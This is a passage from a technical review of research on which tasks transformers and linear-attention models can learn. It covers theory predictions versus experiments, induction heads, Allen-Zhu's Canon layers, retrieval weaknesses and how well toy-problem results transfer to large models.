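Majority is a clear counterexample to theories in which a head can attend to only a fixed number of positions. Small transformers learned the task and solved inputs eight times as long as any in training.

In the retrieval tasks, combining two steps was much harder than doing either one alone. At every size, networks could fetch the symbol at a given address. They could also learn the parity of two or three hidden bits whose positions never changed, but not the parity of two or three bits whose addresses varied from one input to the next.

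No position encoding worked for every task. Sinusoidal encoding, which adds a fixed pattern of waves to the embeddings, generalised when the task was to look up addresses from a limited range. Relative encodings, which describe the distance between two tokens, worked for one-hop induction.

For one type of bracket with unlimited nesting, the only network that succeeded had no position encoding and a marker at the start of its input. We would expect this if it had learned to count brackets, as the C-RASP program does.

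That program also works if it checks for a maximum depth, but networks failed to generalise when nesting was limited to four levels. One possible reason is that the limit demands more precision. In a random balanced string of 256 pairs with unlimited nesting, the depth typically reaches the twenties, so the network rarely has to tell neighbouring depths apart. With a limit of four, it has to do so often, because the string keeps returning to depths of 0 and 4.

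### How often each theory was right

The number of predictions that matched the results was:

| Theory | Same size | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
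| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always answering "hard" | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

The totals differ because some experiments left tasks out. The length tests used a limited range of addresses, which changes the predictions for those tasks, and three examples in a prompt aren't enough to determine which bits are hidden. Sensitivity gives no predictions for the bracket, induction or graph tasks.

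The last row is a baseline calculated from the results, not a theory. C-RASP comfortably beats it on trained transformers. On the pretrained models, every theory does worse than always answering "hard", because those models solved only two of the 17 tasks, so C-RASP's lead over the other theories there is not very impressive.

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that predictions of "hard" were much more accurate than predictions of "easy". In the same-size results across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. Twelve of the 34 came from the two path-finding tasks, on which the theories don't disagree. Without those tasks, 22 of the remaining 28 "hard" predictions were still right.

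This asymmetry is unsurprising because a prediction of "easy" usually rests on a hand-built construction, which training may never find, or on an upper limit that doesn't exclude the task. TC⁰'s low score mostly reflects the second problem. Its theorem does not imply that transformers can solve everything in TC⁰, so these results don't contradict it, but they show that it is a poor predictor.

Some predictions are also about a different version of the task from the one in the experiment. For addition, the predictions are about checking a proposed sum, but the networks had to write the sum. Checking is predicted to be easy based on its low sensitivity, because a random proposed sum is almost always wrong and flipping a bit rarely changes whether it is correct. We can infer little from this about how hard it is to add.

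### Did induction refute C-RASP?

C-RASP is the only one of the seven theories that classifies one-hop induction as hard, but transformers learned the task and generalised to longer inputs in 5 of the 27 configurations. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the misclassification to C-RASP's lack of retrieval by content.

The proof that C-RASP can't do induction relies on the fact that the task requires finding the most recent earlier copy of a symbol, however far back it is. The flip-flop task has the same difficulty, and transformers fail to generalise on it.

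The induction experiment hardly tested long distances, though. Its sequences used four symbols, and each symbol after the first was equally likely to be any of the three that differed from the one before it. The chance that a symbol's most recent earlier copy is more than eight positions back is (2/3)⁷, or about 6%. A network that looked back only eight positions would be right at least 94% of the time, and 92.5% was enough to pass. C-RASP with positional operations can also check eight fixed distances, and the networks that succeeded used relative encodings, which make such checks easy. We would need tests with distant copies to know whether these networks had learned induction or only this short-range version.

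The proof requires at least five symbols for two hops and six for three, but the experiments used four, so the formal result doesn't quite cover the tasks that the networks failed.

Another experiment is better evidence that C-RASP omits something important. Altabaa and colleagues gave networks a list of L keys in random order, each with a value of +1 or −1, and asked for the value of one key. One softmax head can solve this with a width of only log₂ L + 2. A C-RASP program doesn't know which key it will need, so before the question arrives, its counts must distinguish all 2ᴸ possible lists of values. Each of its s counts has at most L + 1 possible values, so

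(L + 1)ˢ ≥ 2ᴸ

For 1,024 keys, this means at least 103 counts, compared with a width of 12 for the softmax head. The argument is much the same as the one about copying with a fixed-size state.

It also qualifies an earlier proof, recounted in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), that C-RASP can express everything that finite-precision transformers can. The proof still holds, but the C-RASP program may have to be exponentially larger than the transformer.

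With 64 keys, ordinary transformers scored 100% on every seed, while transformers restricted to uniform attention scored about 55% (chance is 50%). The bound requires only 11 counts for 64 keys, and the larger restricted networks were 256 wide, so their failure probably has more to do with learning than with expressiveness. Altabaa and colleagues also raise this possibility.

### Why did parity fail at eight bits?

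Four theories correctly predicted that parity would be hard. Three of them, Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP, predicted it because no single solution of the kind they allow computes parity at every input length. This reasoning can't explain the failure at eight bits, where a lookup table would be enough.

Over a training run, the network saw each of the 256 possible strings about 2,000 times and still didn't fit the answers. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that Sensitivity comes closest to the real mechanism, because it concerns how hard the weights are to find.

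The evidence for that mechanism is limited. Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns long inputs, so it gives no clear prediction for eight bits. A run of 2,048 steps might also have ended during a plateau like the one Hahn and Rofin saw before their transformers learned parity at 25 bits. The appendices of Altabaa and colleagues don't report longer runs or other learning rates for parity, so it's unclear whether eight-bit parity is hard for this network or only for this way of training it.

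### How much depends on the recipe?

Results on brackets of one type with unlimited nesting depended heavily on the training set-up. In the same-size experiment, the network failed on strings of 256 pairs even with 65,536 training examples. In the length experiment, a network half as wide solved strings of that length after training on 8,192 examples with at most 32 pairs. Position encoding may explain the difference, since the successful network had none and the other had rotary encoding, but the mixture of lengths in training could also have helped.

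The edge task changed from hard to easy when every edge had a label and the question came first, and one of the 27 configurations also generalised to size 256. Two and three hops might become learnable in a similar way. The four-layer network is deep enough for them by Sanford and colleagues' construction, and training on a mixture of short and long chains worked in their experiments.

If these three results in the same-size experiment were "easy" instead, C-RASP's score would fall from 16 to 13, level with TC⁰ and MPC. Star-free would rise to 16, and AC⁰ and BAPO to 15. The ranking of the theories therefore depends heavily on how Altabaa and colleagues trained the networks.

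The 90% pass mark also affects which tasks count as easy. With the extra labels, the edge task narrowly missed it at size 128, where the best seed scored 87%, but still counted as easy because the network passed at size 256. The threshold is also much stricter for tasks that require more outputs. Majority requires only one, but a bracket string of 256 pairs requires 513, so the network would have to be right about 99.98% of the time at each position to pass, assuming independent errors.

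Counting only the best seed, by contrast, makes tasks look easier than they are. Parity of a few hidden bits was classed as easy, although at most one of the 25 runs succeeded at each size from 64 upwards. The success on unlimited nesting came from one seed in one configuration. These results show that training can find a solution, but not that it usually does.

### Pretrained models with and without reasoning

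Without reasoning, the pretrained models reliably solved only the AND of all bits and the edge task, both of which involve checking a list for one item. On short inputs, they had some success with majority and address lookup, but they failed at size 128. By contrast, small transformers succeeded on majority and address lookup but failed on the edge task without the extra labels. All these models are transformers or are thought to be, so a theory of the architecture alone can't explain the difference.

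When Altabaa and colleagues kept the same prompts but let GPT-5 reason before answering, it solved every task up to size 128 except brackets, addition, and the AND of bits at three given addresses. It solved parity, three-hop induction, and even the path-finding tasks, which no theory had classed as easy.

The test itself may have caused some of the remaining failures. For brackets, the model had to list every legal next symbol after every prefix, or 257 lists for 128 pairs, and Altabaa and colleagues think this format was probably the problem. For addition, the model ran out of tokens on between 3% and 25% of the answers, depending on the format, and these counted as wrong. Leaving them out would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some sizes, but no grade would have changed. The failure on three addresses is odd, because GPT-5 could find the parity of three addressed bits.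 With 128 test questions and two equally likely answers, seven mistakes were enough to fail a task.

GPT-5's success with reasoning doesn't contradict the predictions of "hard", which apply to a single pass. Since the prompts were the same, GPT-5 must have understood most of the tasks that it couldn't solve without writing out steps, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the earlier failures.

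## Whether findings on toy problems hold in large models

In the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers learned majority, but far larger pretrained models failed at it when they had to answer without writing out steps. A result on a toy problem therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a large language model. Researchers still use toy problems to draw conclusions about large models, for example that a language model without attention will be bad at using facts from its prompt. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

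1. The toy problem isolates one operation, such as looking up a value by its key.
2. The work we want from the large model requires this operation.
3. Training on ordinary data produces the operation in the large model.
4. Nothing else in the large model can do the same job.

Each assumption can fail on its own. If ordinary text rarely requires lookup, a network that is bad at lookup may still predict text well. If text requires lookup but contains too few examples of it, even a suitable architecture may not learn it. If the model has another way to get the same answer, a weakness in one mechanism may not matter.

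### Induction heads in language models

Induction heads, the attention heads that complete A B … A with B, are a good test case because researchers have looked for them in language models of many sizes. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training. Reading an algorithm from a large model's weights is very hard, so they identified induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counted if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's score. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on phrases memorised in training.

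Olsson and colleagues found these heads in models of every size, provided the model had more than one layer. The heads formed during a short period early in training, which shows up as a bump in the loss curve. The models also gained most of their in-context learning in this period, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. When they changed the architecture in ways that affected when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted to match.

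"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, partly by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. However, it had strong causal evidence only for small models, where researchers could switch off heads and measure the effect. For large models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, and something else that changed in that period could have caused the improvement.

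*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off induction heads in larger models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, that had to predict a synthetic sequence from its earlier part. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance. Switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads had little effect. The largest model became much worse but stayed above chance, so either it had another way to do part of the task or the test for induction heads had missed some.

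Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Switching off even a small share of the induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to nearly random. With these heads off, the models did little better on language tasks with worked examples in the prompt than without them.

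### How much in-context learning do they explain?

Newer results suggest that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from examples. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared the two kinds of head in three models. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance on 19 tasks with worked examples more than removing induction heads did. But removing induction heads did more damage to the measure based on loss at early and late tokens. According to the paper, Yin and Steinhardt had observed the same pattern in 2025.

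These findings narrow Olsson and colleagues' claim more than they contradict it. Olsson and colleagues deliberately measured in-context learning by loss, and induction heads are still the more important kind of head on that measure. The hypothesis looks weaker if in-context learning means picking up a task from a few examples, as it does for many people.

The newer results are harder to reconcile with those of Crosbie and Shutova, who found induction heads essential for learning from examples. The results may differ because some heads fit both definitions, so removing all the induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. A fair comparison has to treat the overlapping heads separately.

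How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning* compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that ran the same layers repeatedly. Removing a large share of the induction heads lowered the scores of the other two models more than the ordinary model's.

There is good evidence that ordinary training produces the induction operation found in toy problems, but much weaker support for the assumption that nothing else can do the same job.

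### Choosing architectures by their toy scores

Finding a familiar mechanism in a large model doesn't show whether toy problems can predict which architecture will work best. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tried to turn such predictions into a design method. They hypothesized that an architecture's performance comes mainly from how efficiently it does a range of small token manipulations.

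The tests by Poli and colleagues included recall, selective copying, memorisation, and compressing a sequence into a single vector. In harder versions of recall, the keys and values were several tokens long or had irrelevant tokens between them. Each test took only minutes of training. The researchers gave the recurrent designs equal total state sizes, because otherwise a design with a larger state could do better at recall regardless of its update rule.

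They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Architectures with higher scores on the toy problems tended to have lower perplexity when each model made the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The hybrids they designed using these tests had up to 20% lower perplexity than the best transformer, convolutional and recurrent baselines.

This was early evidence that toy scores can help to choose an architecture. However, the correlation was strongest among designs of the same type, so the scores may be better for refining a design than for choosing between attention and recurrence. Poli and colleagues also used the scores to decide which candidates to scale up, so their results provide less evidence about whether a low score is a good reason to reject a design.

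Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of success because it averages over all tokens. In the models that Arora and colleagues compared, a small share of tokens accounted for most of the perplexity gap between architectures. A model could therefore have good perplexity and still be unreliable at looking things up.

### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, also used toy problems to compare architectures, but made them harder. He trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on five tasks, with no written steps:

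| Task | Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow up to 16 links through a shuffled list of pointers |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything that a given item depends on, in a valid order |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Memorise invented biographies after seeing each one 100 times |
| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Work out nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 |
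| Lano | Language structure | Produce strings that obey a grammar with nested rules |

These tasks led him to what he calls Canon layers, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody with a delay. A Canon layer adds a weighted mixture of the current vector and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector at position t, the w's are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This is a short convolution with a residual connection, so it can replace the first attention layer of the induction circuit. Canon layers can go before attention, inside it, before the MLP and inside the MLP.

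With all four Canon layers, transformers could follow two to four times as many links in Depo. Saving one attention layer can't explain this gain, and Canon layers in only the first block recovered little of it. In some runs, Canon layers made no difference to how quickly the model learned to follow one link but helped a great deal with longer chains. Allen-Zhu concludes that they mainly help the model build on short chains when it learns longer ones. He thinks an ordinary transformer could reach similar accuracy with enough training.

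The experiments also changed how the linear models compared. Gated linear attention, in which the old state fades as new tokens arrive, did badly in its original form. Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, did much better, but it already contained a short convolution. Without the convolution, Mamba2 dropped to the level of gated linear attention. With Canon layers, gated linear attention matched or beat Mamba2 and came close to Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forget gate to DeltaNet. The original gap between gated linear attention and Mamba2 was therefore largely due to the convolution rather than to how each model updates its state.

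Even with Canon layers, the linear models could follow only a quarter to half as many links as transformers, though they stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter. They had enough memory for the task, since one version of Depo needs fewer than 1,700 bits to store all its pointers, and the state of Mamba2 held about 1.2 million numbers across its 12 layers. Allen-Zhu attributes the failures to small errors in storing and retrieving links, which add up over a chain.

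He then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, and most of the differences disappeared. Changing only the random seed could move a benchmark score by several percentage points, more than most of the gains he was looking for.

### The predictions at 8 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 larger models from scratch in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* to find out whether the differences were absent or only hidden by noise. The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. One run of the largest size cost about $100,000, so he tried two or three learning rates for each design instead of repeating runs with different random seeds.

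Transformers with Canon layers did better in every matched comparison. At 8 billion parameters, the average over 13 benchmarks rose from 66.9 to 67.7, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, rose from 60.6 to 62.4. The model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens, which Allen-Zhu rounds to 30%. The reduction was 32% at 3 billion parameters and 25% at 1.3 billion.

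These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the convolution, because the models with Canon layers also used rotary position encoding on only a quarter of each head's dimensions, a combination that had worked better in the smaller experiments. The saving is measured in tokens. The saving in training time is smaller, since Canon layers make each training step slower, and Allen-Zhu estimates it at about 20% with the original implementation. A faster version adds only 2% to 3% to the time each step takes.

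For the linear models, he improved gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet by shrinking a large output gate and using the saved parameters elsewhere. He also gave these two models and Mamba2 the same state size and division of parameters. Gated DeltaNet led gated linear attention by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average without the added Canon layers. Adding the layers brought the two within 0.3 points of each other and made their training losses almost identical.

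This is good evidence that the two designs learn similar things from web text, though "matching" needs qualification. At 8 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet had led by only 0.4 points to begin with, and it kept a 1-point lead on MMLU. Standard benchmarks also barely test state tracking, where the delta rule has a theoretical advantage. These runs kept β between 0 and 1, so Gated DeltaNet couldn't use the wider range that lets DeltaNet swap two entries.

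### Good benchmark scores and poor retrieval

Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers beat even the improved transformers on the benchmark average at every size. Allen-Zhu then gave the models a much simpler test, in which they read the birth years of five people, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and had to give one person's year. Picking one of the five years at random would be right 20% of the time.

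| Unrelated tokens | Transformers, 8 billion parameters | Linear models, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |

The gap at 500 tokens was larger in smaller models, where the worst linear model scored 72.5%. Even the largest linear models make some mistakes at that length, on a task that transformers do almost perfectly. By 2,000 tokens, still well within the length they were trained on, the gap is very large.

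A popular retrieval test did not reveal the problem. The test hides an artificial sentence about a "special magic number" in a long text, and all the models scored at least 99.4% on it at about 500 tokens. Allen-Zhu thinks this sentence is easy to remember because it stands out, whereas a birth year looks like the surrounding text.

These results suggest that real work does not always require the operation tested by the toy problem. Linear models can do very well on benchmarks that mostly test stored knowledge, so a person who wants a model to answer from memory may lose little by choosing one. Their weakness on the toy problem could be serious when the model has to answer questions about a supplied document.

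The states of these models were easily large enough to hold five names and years, so the counting argument about fixed-size states doesn't apply. The models had apparently not learned to use their memory reliably for this task. This fits the contrast Lindqvist and Orvieto found between single recurrent layers trained on recall and language models trained on ordinary text.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

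Allen-Zhu's own comparison of the small and large experiments includes these predictions:

| Prediction from small models | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Improvement in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, less rotary encoding helps on longer inputs | Yes | Consistent, but not tested separately from Canon layers |
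| Canon layers help gated linear attention most and Mamba2 least | Not visible | Yes for training loss, mixed for benchmarks |
| Gated linear attention with Canon layers matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Differences within the noise | Yes on the benchmark average |
| Linear models retrieve poorly | Yes, but less clearly | Yes |
| Linear models learn chains of lookups more slowly | No model learned two steps | No model reliably learned two steps |

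He marks the first five as confirmed in the large runs, but two of these seem less certain. The runs changed the rotary encoding and the Canon layers together, so they can't show which one helped with longer inputs. At 3 billion parameters, Mamba2 gained 1.2 points on the benchmark average, the same as gated linear attention and more than Gated DeltaNet, although the predicted order does hold for training loss at every size.

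Allen-Zhu also lists the smaller output gate as a success, but he doesn't report the experiments behind it. The remaining predictions still have an impressive record, given that they came from models about 80 times smaller than the largest ones they were meant to apply to.

He goes further and concludes that small synthetic experiments can distinguish architectures better than real training does. For Canon layers, the larger runs support him, because a difference that was invisible after 100 billion tokens appeared after a trillion. But if we always blame a missing effect on a weak experiment, no result could count against the toy prediction. Real training has not yet confirmed or refuted the claim about chains of lookups, because none of the architectures learned the skill.

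### How independent is the evidence?

One person designed the five tasks, the Canon layer, the large training runs and the birth-year test. He could have favoured tasks on which local mixing helps, even without meaning to. He had also worked on several of the tasks before using them to compare architectures.

Some features of the work reduce this concern. The large runs used web text and standard benchmarks, which he didn't design. His ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia trained on the same data with the same number of tokens, so the baseline doesn't seem weak. The code and results are public, though the weights of the linear models are not.

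The prediction about Gated DeltaNet may not have come before all the evidence that supports it. Part 4.1 first appeared in May 2025, and he released the large transformers in July. But he added the Gated DeltaNet experiments to a later version of Part 4.1, which also mentions preliminary results from the larger runs.

Other researchers have found similar effects of local mixing on toy problems. For example, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that adding a convolution let a one-layer transformer solve associative recall. Several architectures that came before Canon layers also used short convolutions, including Mamba and a transformer called Primer.

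Allen-Zhu notes that two much larger open models have since adopted short convolutions. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, applies them to keys and values, and Marin 535B-A23B applies them to keys. Both also apply them to the outputs of attention and the MLP. The developers evidently thought the convolutions were worth including, but adoption is weaker evidence that they help than a comparison of the same model with and without them.

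The retrieval weakness has better independent support. Jelassi and colleagues had already found it when they tested smaller Mamba models on phone-book lookup. Waleffe and colleagues, whom Allen-Zhu cites, found similar trouble in an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and saw an improvement when they combined Mamba2 with attention.

### Skills that ordinary text doesn't teach

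The clearest failure of transfer in Part 4.2 involved a chain of only two lookups. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then linked each of three new people to one of the first three who was born in the same year. The model had to give one new person's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time.

Almost every model scored within 5 points of guessing when the prompt contained no unrelated text and was only about 100 tokens long. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. Allen-Zhu also tried hybrids and other wordings, but neither gave reliable results.

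Small transformers with Canon layers had followed chains of up to 16 links in Depo, so the large models' failure at two lookups probably wasn't due to a limit on what the architecture can represent. The small models had trained on many examples of chains, including short ones, whereas the large models had trained only on web text, which probably contains few examples that require the same skill.

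A similar difference may explain why the pretrained models in Altabaa and colleagues' study failed at majority and address lookup. The small transformers had trained on each task, while the pretrained models had only a description and three examples. Training on ordinary data doesn't produce every operation that an architecture can easily learn, so it is risky to infer that a language model has a skill because a small transformer learned it.

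Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of retrieval and multi-step reasoning early in training because, he argues, such skills are hard to add later without something close to continued pretraining. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed only the last part of training and showed that starting late can work, at least for simple recall, though it made general prediction slightly worse. To test this directly for tasks that require two lookups, researchers could add the same examples early in some training runs and late in others.

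The birth-year tests used base models that had to answer immediately, so they don't show that models with further training, or models that write out their reasoning, would fail. In the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved a three-step lookup when it could reason first.

### Can one task's best architecture suit another?

An architecture that works better on a toy problem may be better only for that problem. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by learning some of a transformer's normally fixed functions during training. They replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP and the softmax in attention with curves made of adjustable straight segments.

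For each task, they trained eight networks that shared the same curves but had different weights. They adjusted the curves on data that the weights didn't train on, so that the curves wouldn't be tailored to one set of weights. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch, so any improvement had to come from the architecture, not from weights learned earlier.

The tuned architectures did much better on the tasks they were tuned for, which included copying, recall, brackets and several kinds of arithmetic. On ordinary addition and a small version of Mano, they learned two to three times as fast, and results varied less between seeds. When trained to copy sequences of up to 10 tokens, they also copied longer ones better, though not perfectly.

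However, few of these benefits carried over to other tasks. The main exceptions were closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many tuned architectures did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they weren't tuned for. On natural language and computer code, tuning gave smaller improvements, but they transferred much better between datasets.

This is a good reason not to choose an architecture by its score on one toy problem, but it is weaker evidence against using several problems together. Teney and colleagues' adjustable curves could adapt very closely to a single narrow task, while a Canon layer is one simple operation that helped on all five of Allen-Zhu's tasks. Teney and colleagues suggest next tuning an architecture on many tasks at once, which would show whether the specialisation can be avoided.

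Their replacement for softmax may also have hidden drawbacks. Like linear attention, it compares queries and keys through a sum of products, each a function of the query times a function of the key. This can work well on short toy inputs, but on long ones it could bring back the memory limits of a fixed-size state.

### Are copying and recall too shallow?

Allen-Zhu objects to ranking architectures by copying or associative recall, because small, shallow networks can solve both. He thinks such tasks can't measure how well an architecture uses depth. He also avoids tests of length generalisation, because their results vary too much with the random seed, and tasks that a model could solve by calling a calculator.

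He excludes the addition of large numbers. He mentions that Llama3-70B gets 452352 + 547647 wrong and says that such failures usually reflect too little training data, not a weakness in the architecture. But this example is unusually hard because every pair of digits adds up to 9, so adding 1 to either number would cause a carry in all six columns. More data might help, but so might writing the units digit first, which helped small networks.

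In *CogScale*, Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026) argue for testing architectures with little compute before expensive training. Their benchmark has 14 tasks with adjustable difficulty, including copying, recall and induction. They see little point in scaling up an architecture that can't do such basic tasks or performs far worse than a standard transformer.

Making the tasks harder revealed differences between the architectures. On copying, the error of an echo state network (a recurrent network whose internal connections stay random) rose from 0 to 0.70, while transformers remained nearly perfect. But Bendi-Ouis and colleagues tested only models with 1,000 to 100,000 parameters, so they didn't check whether the same differences appear in language models.

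The two positions are compatible if we use shallow tasks only to detect serious weaknesses. Allen-Zhu's own birth-year test is a simple recall task, and it revealed a difference between 8-billion-parameter models that did not show up on standard benchmarks. But Mamba2 learned one-step recall in the small experiments even with a single layer, so passing an easy recall test after training on it doesn't guarantee reliable recall after training on web text.

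Using such tests to reject architectures can rule out good ones. Researchers who tried too few learning rates could have rejected Mamba for failing a recall task it can solve. A test that required every architecture to learn parity would have rejected the transformer. Comparing new designs with a transformer, as Bendi-Ouis and colleagues propose, avoids that mistake but favours designs with the transformer's strengths. A recurrent network that tracks state much better than a transformer could still fail the comparison because it is worse at recall.
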